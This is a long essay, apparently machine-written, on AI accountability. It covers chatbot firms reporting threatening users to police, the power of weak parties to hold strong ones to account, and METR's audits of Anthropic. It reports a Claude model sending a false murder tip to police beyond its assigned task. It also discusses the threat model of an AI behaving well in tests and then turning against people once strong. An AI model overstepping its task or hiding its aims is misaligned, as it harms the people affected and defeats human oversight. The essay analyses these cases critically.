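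The Tumbler Ridge cases differ from a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University mainly in what OpenAI knew. In the Florida suit, a widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has also told the court that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company. If nobody at OpenAI had read the gunman's chats, its defence on the duty to warn is stronger than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where staff had debated what to do about one particular account. That defence would not answer her claim that ChatGPT helped him.

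### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic has reported users to the police. On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September. *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the sheriff as saying she used AI like a "diary".

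Nobody can know whether this prevented a shooting. The charge raises a difficulty, because Florida's law covers threats made in a way that lets another person see them. That presumably excludes a private paper diary but might include a chat that Anthropic's staff can read, though the woman may never have imagined that anyone would.

In August Anthropic reported a San Francisco man who allegedly claimed to have a rifle and to have the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". He told a newspaper he was joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him. In Dominican Republic Post's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, the civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes says that forcing companies to build surveillance systems is probably going too far, but accepts that AI gives people information that could help them carry out mass killings. Fazl Barez, an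 AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in the same article that current models cannot reliably tell hypothetical talk from real danger, so a low threshold for reporting could catch a novelist working on a murder plot.

Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to share data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm. The policy therefore permits the company to report users but doesn't specify when the company will do so. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) criticises the company for making two referrals in six weeks without a published threshold.

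### A million false alarms

A calculation shows why the threshold matters. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom will attack someone this year unless stopped. A detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would find 990 real threats and flag 999,999 harmless people. Only about one flag in 1,011 would be correct, even though the detector is far better than anything Barez thinks possible today.

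Human reviewers could remove most of the false flags. Suppose they recognise 90% of the real threats among the flags and wrongly accept 1% of the harmless ones. The company could also report only those users who name a target and mention a weapon. Suppose a third of the remaining real threats and 1% of the remaining harmless users meet that condition.

| Whom the company reports | Real threats reported | Harmless users reported | Real threats missed |
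|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the detector flags | 990 | 999,999 | 10 |
| Those whom reviewers also find credible | 891 | about 10,000 | 109 |
| Those who also name a target and a weapon | 297 | about 100 | 703 |

Reporting every flag would overwhelm the police, who would probably start ignoring the reports. Under the strictest rule, about three in four reports are correct, but the company misses most of the attackers. Requiring an identifiable victim similarly spares many harmless people but misses attackers who never say whom they have in mind.

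The review is affordable. At ten minutes per flag, reviewing a million flags takes about 167,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 100 full-time reviewers. Hand's formula would easily justify paying them if they helped to prevent even one massacre. The heavier burden falls on the 10,000 harmless people whom the police might visit, some in a mental health crisis, and on users who stop confiding in a chatbot that had been urging them to get help.

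These numbers are a good argument against requiring companies to report every suspicious message, but a much weaker excuse for ignoring a case that trained staff have read and found credible. By then, the chance that the threat is real has risen from one in a million to about one in twelve in the example, and it would be higher still for a user who describes a specific plan.

A sensible duty might therefore begin when a company's reviewers conclude that a threat is credible and serious. American law already has a similar rule for images of child sexual abuse, which online services must report when they know about them but need not search for. However, a company could avoid such a duty by reviewing nothing. Lawmakers could require large chatbot companies to review the most serious flags from whatever monitoring they already do, though a company might then monitor less.

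### Who should decide

An AI model should probably not contact the police on its own. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to generate and perform example tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A model used by millions of people could send many such tips before anyone noticed. A model can still point out the danger within the conversation and suggest where to find help, as OpenAI asked in its 2025 Model Spec.

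Leaving the decision entirely to the company is also unsatisfactory. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits allege that OpenAI put its reputation ahead of the danger, and that the decision lay with its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. A company also has an obvious conflict of interest when a user threatens its chief executive. And if courts punish companies only for missing threats, companies will tend to report too much, since harmless users bear most of the burden of false alarms.

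It seems better for legislatures to set the threshold, after a public debate about privacy, and for trained reviewers with no responsibility for the company's image to apply it. An outside body could then check a sample of their decisions, including decisions not to report. Those matter because a missed warning may stay in the company's files until someone dies, while a wrongful arrest usually comes to light. Reports could also go to people other than the police. For a distressed teenager who has made no definite threat, a local crisis team might do more good and less harm.

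### Software flaws that nobody has time to fix

A warning helps only if someone can act on it. AI systems can find security flaws in software faster than the people who maintain it can fix them.

Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the maintainer a fixed period, often 90 days, before publishing it. The deadline puts pressure on slow companies and lets users protect themselves. This practice works badly when an AI system sends hundreds of reports to one volunteer. Suppose she can fix five flaws a week and receives 400 reports at once. After 90 days, about 13 weeks, she has fixed 65. If the AI system then publishes everything, attackers learn about 335 unfixed flaws. If it publishes nothing, users stay exposed without knowing it, and an attacker with a similar AI system may find the same flaws.

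The finder can do a lot to avoid this choice. It can check that each flaw is real and put the most dangerous ones first, so that the volunteer repairs the worst 20 within a month. It can also send a tested repair with each report. If that doubled her pace, she would fix 130 flaws before the deadline instead of 65. She would still have to check every repair, because a bad one can break software that thousands of people use. The finder may therefore also need to pay for more maintainers. Past a certain point, spending on repairs for known flaws would do more good than spending on finding new ones.

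Whether the finder owes all this depends partly on who the finder is. A student who comes across one flaw has probably done her duty by reporting it privately. An AI company that searches thousands of programs has chosen to create the backlog, and can predict that volunteers will not keep up. If it also sells models that help attackers find flaws, it is adding to the danger as well as warning people about it. Its duty to help with repairs then rests on what it has done as well as on its ability to help, and even common law imposes some duty on people who create a danger.

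## Whether the weaker can hold the stronger to account

A volunteer who maintains free software can complain that an AI company has sent her more reports of flaws than she can handle, but she may have no way to make the company listen. Some philosophers thought that such weakness affects what the stronger side owes, as well as the weaker side's chances of getting it.

### Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier

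In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that God's right to rule comes from his irresistible power, not from having created people or done them good. Hobbes thought that without a government, everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule. People give up that right because they are roughly equal. Even the weakest can kill the strongest by a trick or with help, so everyone is safer under a common ruler. Someone whom nobody could resist would have had no reason to give it up. Hobbes applied this to the biblical story of Job, a good man who loses his children, property and health. When Job asks why, God answers by describing his own power, which Hobbes thought was enough to justify Job's suffering.

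David Hume (1751), in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought "the laws of humanity" would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would owe them no justice, so the creatures could own nothing and would have no right to demand gentle treatment. For Hume, rules of justice exist because they are useful to everyone who follows them, and people who can take what they want have no use for such rules.

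Hume added that superiority over Native Americans had tempted Europeans to imagine themselves in this position, and to throw off justice and even humanity. This is a good reason to be cautious about his argument, because the strong are poor judges of whether the weak are helpless and gain a lot by concluding that they are.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) bases morality on mutual advantage. Rational people accept limits because everyone gains from cooperating under them. Suppose a farmer alone grows 10 tonnes of grain, a machine alone grows 100, and together they grow 130. Cooperation adds 20 tonnes, and Gauthier's rule for dividing gains would give each side 10 of them. A better machine grows 1,000 tonnes alone, but the farmer gets in its way, so together they grow only 1,005. Apart they would grow 1,010, so there is nothing to gain from an agreement. Gauthier also forbids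 people to make themselves better off by making others worse off, but their reason to obey is that they expect to cooperate.

Gauthier accepted that animals and people born with the most severe disabilities fall outside a morality of this kind. Many readers take that as a strong reason to think he has left something out, since a severely disabled child plainly has claims on others whether or not they benefit from her.

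Even if these arguments are sound, they do not yet apply to AI. A company with very capable models still needs electricity, chips and customers, and courts can fine it. But if claims of justice depend on the power to resist or to contribute, people's claims would weaken as machines took over more of their work.

### Demands that do not depend on strength

Peter Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) describes how people hold each other responsible. Someone who accidentally treads on a man's hand while trying to help him may hurt him as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but only the contempt gives him reason for resentment. Resentment responds to the attitude behind an act and expresses a demand for some basic goodwill. People drop the demand if the other person slipped, was pushed, or is a small child, but not just because the other person is strong. Hume's creatures could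 therefore resent cruel treatment with good reason, even if nobody else noticed.

Strawson contrasted this with the "objective attitude", in which people regard someone as a problem to manage or treat. This attitude suits most current AI systems fairly well, since an engineer who finds a fault in a model repairs it without resenting it. A very capable agent might also come to regard people this way, handling their complaints as symptoms instead of answering them.

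Strawson mostly described a practice, which leaves open whether the weak have a right to make the demands they do. Stephen Darwall tries to show that they have. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he considers a man whose foot someone is standing on. The man could point out that his foot hurts, which is a reason for anyone to help. He could also demand that the other person move, which assumes that he has the authority to make demands about his own foot. That authority does not depend on whether he could push the other person off.

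Darwall also develops an argument from the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf that works well against Hobbes. A robber's threat gives his victim a reason to hand over her purse but puts her under no obligation. For God's commands to create duties and not just fear, people must be able to accept them as legitimate and blame themselves for disobeying. But anyone who can hold herself to account in this way can also hold others to account. A ruler who says that his subjects *ought* to obey therefore already treats them as people who can make demands in return.

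This argument does not apply to an agent that only threatens people or ignores them. It also assumes the agent can recognise a demand as legitimate. If an AI system cannot, people have to address their demands to the company that runs it.

T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar result by asking what people could justify to each other. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if any principle permitting it is one somebody could reasonably reject. The weak have an obvious objection to a principle that lets the strongest take whatever they need, while the strong can object to a stricter principle only because they would lose an advantage. Bargaining power does not make an objection more reasonable. Scanlon also suggests that a trustee could object on behalf of a being that cannot reason for itself. Such a trustee might be useful when people cannot follow a dispute with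 a much more capable agent.

Darwall and Scanlon make a good case that the software volunteer has a claim on the company, but neither explains how she could enforce it.

### Whether greater beings would have greater claims

Even if standing does not depend on strength, it might depend on something else that a very capable being has more of. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways a being could matter more than a human does.

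A superhuman might have far more of whatever already gives humans their standing, such as the ability to feel pleasure and pain, to reason or to form friendships. But people do not think a moody man deserves more consideration than a calm one because he feels more joy and misery. This suggests that everyone above some threshold counts equally. A superhuman would then be equal to humans, unless the difference was so large that it became a difference in kind. A superhuman might instead have some valuable capacity that humans lack and cannot imagine, as sea turtles cannot imagine cryptocurrency. Schwitzgebel admits he can describe this only abstractly.

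His last route depends on how claims are counted. An AI person, if one existed, might split into a hundred copies and later merge again, so it may have no definite number of claims. Suppose it lives in a town with 60 human voters and splits on the morning of an election. If every copy has a vote, the copies can outvote the humans. An agent that can multiply its claims at will should probably not have each one counted separately, even if each copy matters as much as a human does.

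Greater standing would affect what people owe such a being and how much it must give up for them. If its interests counted ten times as much as a human's, it could refuse to help whenever its own loss was more than a tenth of the human's gain. Scheffler's multiplier also lets an agent give its own interests extra weight, but here everyone else would have to give them that weight too.

Having a higher moral status would not free a being from answering for what it did. Most people think that a human matters more than a dog, but humans are still prosecuted for torturing dogs. Capability may also have little to do with moral status. If neither of two models can feel or want anything, one that proves theorems faster than any mathematician has no more to lose from being switched off than a slower one.

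### Whether greater intelligence brings moral insight

A more tempting reason for deference is that a very capable agent might know better what is right. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers how people should regard hypothetical minds far beyond their own, such as advanced civilisations, superintelligences or gods. He asks why, if there are objective moral truths, humans would be better at finding them than minds that surpass humans in nearly every other kind of knowledge. He suggests that people might then have reason to mostly defer to what such minds think.

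Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, accepts that intelligence probably helps with moral reasoning, citing the observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But he denies that a superintelligence would therefore have good goals. A system whose only final goal is to maximise a shipping firm's profits may understand perfectly well that bribing harbour officials is wrong. It could consider replacing its goal with a better one, but that would reduce profits, so its present goal gives it no reason to change. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win and would work against that aim if he started supporting the other side.

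This weakens the case for deference, though it does not show that a superintelligence would have bad goals, and Dung leaves open how hard it would be to give one good goals. A system with great moral insight and indifferent aims would be very good at producing whatever justification its listeners found convincing. Before people can rely on its moral advice, they need evidence of its aims that does not come from the advice itself.

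Bostrom's paper also contains a point in favour of the weak. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who want the window open, he thinks you may have a moral reason to respect their wishes even if you are strong enough to impose your own. Knowing more than they do about ventilation would not obviously remove that reason.

### Reasons that nobody can see

Philosophers of religion have debated for decades how to judge an agent that knows far more than they do. William Rowe (1979) described a fawn that suffers severe burns in a forest fire and dies in agony several days later. No good seems to come of its suffering, so Rowe concluded that there probably is none, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God probably does not exist. Sceptical theists reply that humans should not expect to see God's reasons, so failing to see them is not good evidence that they don't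 exist. On this view, God's reasons are like a midge in a tent, which a person could easily miss, rather than an elephant, which a person would notice.

Chess illustrates this reasoning. Suppose that 95% of a grandmaster's surprising sacrifices are sound, and that a novice sees the point of a sound one only 5% of the time. If she sees no point in a sacrifice, the chance that it is sound and she has missed the point is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the chance that it is unsound is 0.05. The sacrifice is still about 94.8% likely to be sound, so she has learned almost nothing from failing to understand it. Another grandmaster would see the point of a sound sacrifice 95% of the time. If he saw none, the probability that it was sound would fall to 0.0475 / 0.0975, or just under 49%.

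The novice is right to trust the grandmaster, but only because she started out 95% confident that the player was good, a figure anyone can check by counting games. If she had started with no idea whether the player was good, and put the chance at 50%, she would have ended at about 49%. Religious believers may have independent grounds for thinking that God is good, but with an AI system, whether its aims are good is usually what is in dispute.

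John Danaher compares the debates about AI risk and sceptical theism in *Why AI Doomsayers Are Like Sceptical Theists and Why It Matters* (2015). He examines Bostrom's argument that an AI system might behave well in tests while it is weak, then turn against people once it is strong enough. If so, good behaviour is poor evidence of good aims, just as sceptical theists hold that apparently pointless suffering is poor evidence against God. Critics say sceptical theism leads to paralysis, because anyone who thinks a drowning might serve some hidden good has less reason to prevent it. Danaher suggests the argument about AI could similarly undermine much of what people think they know about AI systems. He leaves open whether that is a reason to reject the argument or an extra reason to worry.

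The problem is less severe if testers can look at more than behaviour. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which evaluators had access to raw chains of thought, the text that a model writes as it works through a task. A model might still write misleading text, but it would have to hide its aims in its reasoning as well as in its actions.

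People who trust a superintelligence can reason as the sceptical theist does about God, and say that a decision that looks harmful probably had reasons too complex for humans to understand. This may be true, and sometimes it is a fair excuse. Suppose a lifeguard orders everyone out of a calm sea. The bathers see no danger, but she has noticed a change in the water's colour that indicates a strong current. Another lifeguard could confirm this, her earlier warnings have usually been right, and clearing the water is part of her job. The bathers should accept that she had reasons they could not see, though she still has to explain them afterwards if the council asks.

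Suppose the machine on the coast sends its floats past a drowning bather, and its owner tells the family that the system had reasons beyond human understanding. If the owner would have said the same wherever the floats had gone, the statement gives the family no information about whether the decision was good, and accepting it would excuse every failure in advance. The same thought could also stop an operator from switching off a system that does something alarming, because she cannot rule out that the system is right.

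The excuse therefore seems reasonable when someone competent could check the reasons, or when the agent has a good record on similar decisions that people could check. It is much weaker when the stakes are far higher than in any of those earlier cases, because a system could do well for years on small decisions and still have the wrong aims for large ones. If the reasons are secret rather than difficult, limited understanding is not the obstacle, and the agent needs a separate justification for withholding them.

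### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defines an actor as accountable to a forum if the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a court, a parliament, a professional body or the public.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients have surgery first. When a patient dies waiting, the system can produce a fluent explanation, but the doctors may be unable to tell whether it describes how the system made the decision or is a plausible story made up afterwards. They can ask questions, but they may not know which ones matter, and the system may have reordered the list many times since. They can judge its overall results by comparing death rates with other hospitals, but they learn little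 about one patient's case that way. As systems grow more capable, the ability to impose consequences lasts longest. A fine will matter to the system's maker, even if not to the system, and the hospital can stop using the system as long as somebody still knows how to manage the list without it.

People can replace some of what they lose by asking for reasons they can check, even if they could not have found those reasons themselves. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes only a moment. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a far larger example, since people only had to trust the computer that checked it and make sure it had checked the right theorem. The hospital's system could likewise point to a blood test that rules out one operation, and a doctor could look up that test. But the system cannot prove that its way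 of weighing a young patient against a sicker old one is fair.

When an agent's reasons are hard to check, independent auditors can examine it on everyone else's behalf. They need skill, access and no stake in the result, and the public must still decide whether to trust them. Limits agreed in advance require the least understanding. If the hospital forbids the system to remove anyone from the list without a doctor's signature, a clerk can check whether it has complied. Such limits will sometimes block a good decision, a drawback already accepted in the case for restraint. Like legal thresholds, they work only if someone can measure what they limit.

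### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment that tested both audits and limits. METR examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff.

METR judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI. If this pace continues, the public and its institutions will have about half as long to adapt to each advance.

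According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the public could not see most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. It listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

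This was unusual for METR. In its report on the four companies earlier in the year, it found that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where it said so. In their October review of another part of Anthropic's risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could veto or redact anything and redacted nothing. But they had seen only the company's internal report. An evaluator with deeper access learns more that a company wants to keep secret, so a better-informed audit can also be harder for outsiders to check.

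The episode also shows how hard it is to apply a limit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic told the public in August with the private version. In public, Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. In private, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97.

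Describing 1.97 as "less than two" is correct but misleading, because with a range of 1.3 to 3, nobody could be sure whether the company was above or below two. A company and its critics should therefore agree in advance what happens when a measurement is too uncertain to show whether a limit has been crossed, since a company that decides this for itself can always wait for better data.

People disagree about how much weight METR's assessments deserve. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong ties of this kind and that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Gyges thinks financial auditors would have to withdraw in such circumstances. Anthropic's *An update on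 independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, but this rule does not address social ties.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, made the case for publishing evidence that month in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and disagree, rather than having to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence would also show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, particularly because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

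METR's conclusions still deserve some weight. METR told the public what kind of evidence was missing. It also contradicted the company on the early-warning threshold, which an evaluator eager to please would probably have avoided. The speed-up is weaker evidence of independence, because investors might welcome it and Anthropic went public the same month.

A British parliamentary committee then asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He thought the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public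 safety.

Anthropic's reason for secrecy is better than an ordinary commercial one, because if rivals could use the material to speed up their own research, publishing it might increase the danger that METR was investigating. But Byrne is right that this is a much weaker argument against letting a committee read the report in private. The remaining worry is leaks, which governments already manage with other secrets.

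Neither METR nor the committee was a complete forum in Bovens's sense. METR could question Anthropic and judge its answers but could not impose consequences. The committee has public authority but cannot fine anyone, and it had too little evidence to question the company well. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would combine legal power with evidence, provided that Congress also had people who could interpret what it received.

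### Handing decisions to AI

Later in November, AI companies argued in public about whether people should give up some decisions to AI altogether. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems once that is safe. They argue that once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, keeping humans in control would be irrational and perhaps wrong. Similarly, they say, if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people who insist on driving cause deaths that the cars would have prevented.

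Mills also listed earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei told an interviewer that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, argued from the Book of Genesis that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity and not to robots. Elon Musk has long expected people to become "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence. People would then be much like Hume's creatures, who depend on gentle treatment but have no right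 to it. Darwall's objection to that position would still apply even if their lives were comfortable.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposes letting AI govern society, even if it would be more efficient, but distinguished this from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios, the news site that published the first report, stood by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

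The two sides are closer than they sound, since all these companies sell systems that take over more and more work. Each side also has a point that the other needs to answer. If letting an AI system make a hospital's emergency decisions would save 1,000 more patients a year, people who keep doctors in charge must explain that choice to the families of the patients who die. People who favour handing these decisions to the system must explain who could correct it if its results got worse or it began to pursue something other than patients' health.

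Amodei's distinction helps, but many tasks together can amount to governing. Suppose a city lets an AI system decide each application for public housing. Each decision is a task, but after 50,000 of them the system has in effect set the city's housing policy, which nobody voted for it to do. Something similar may be happening in AI research. Amodei wants people to supervise the building of new models, but Anthropic reported that Claude was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September.

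It may be more useful to ask whether people can take a decision back. A regulator can check a self-driving car's accident rate, withdraw its licence and leave people to drive themselves, so letting the car drive does not give up the authority to decide who drives. The city could keep the same authority over housing if it publishes the system's results, lets applicants appeal to a person and retains officers who know how to do the work. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening. People could then lose control without formally surrendering it. The council would still have the legal right to switch the housing system off, but if its experienced officers had retired years before, doing so could leave thousands of families without a home.
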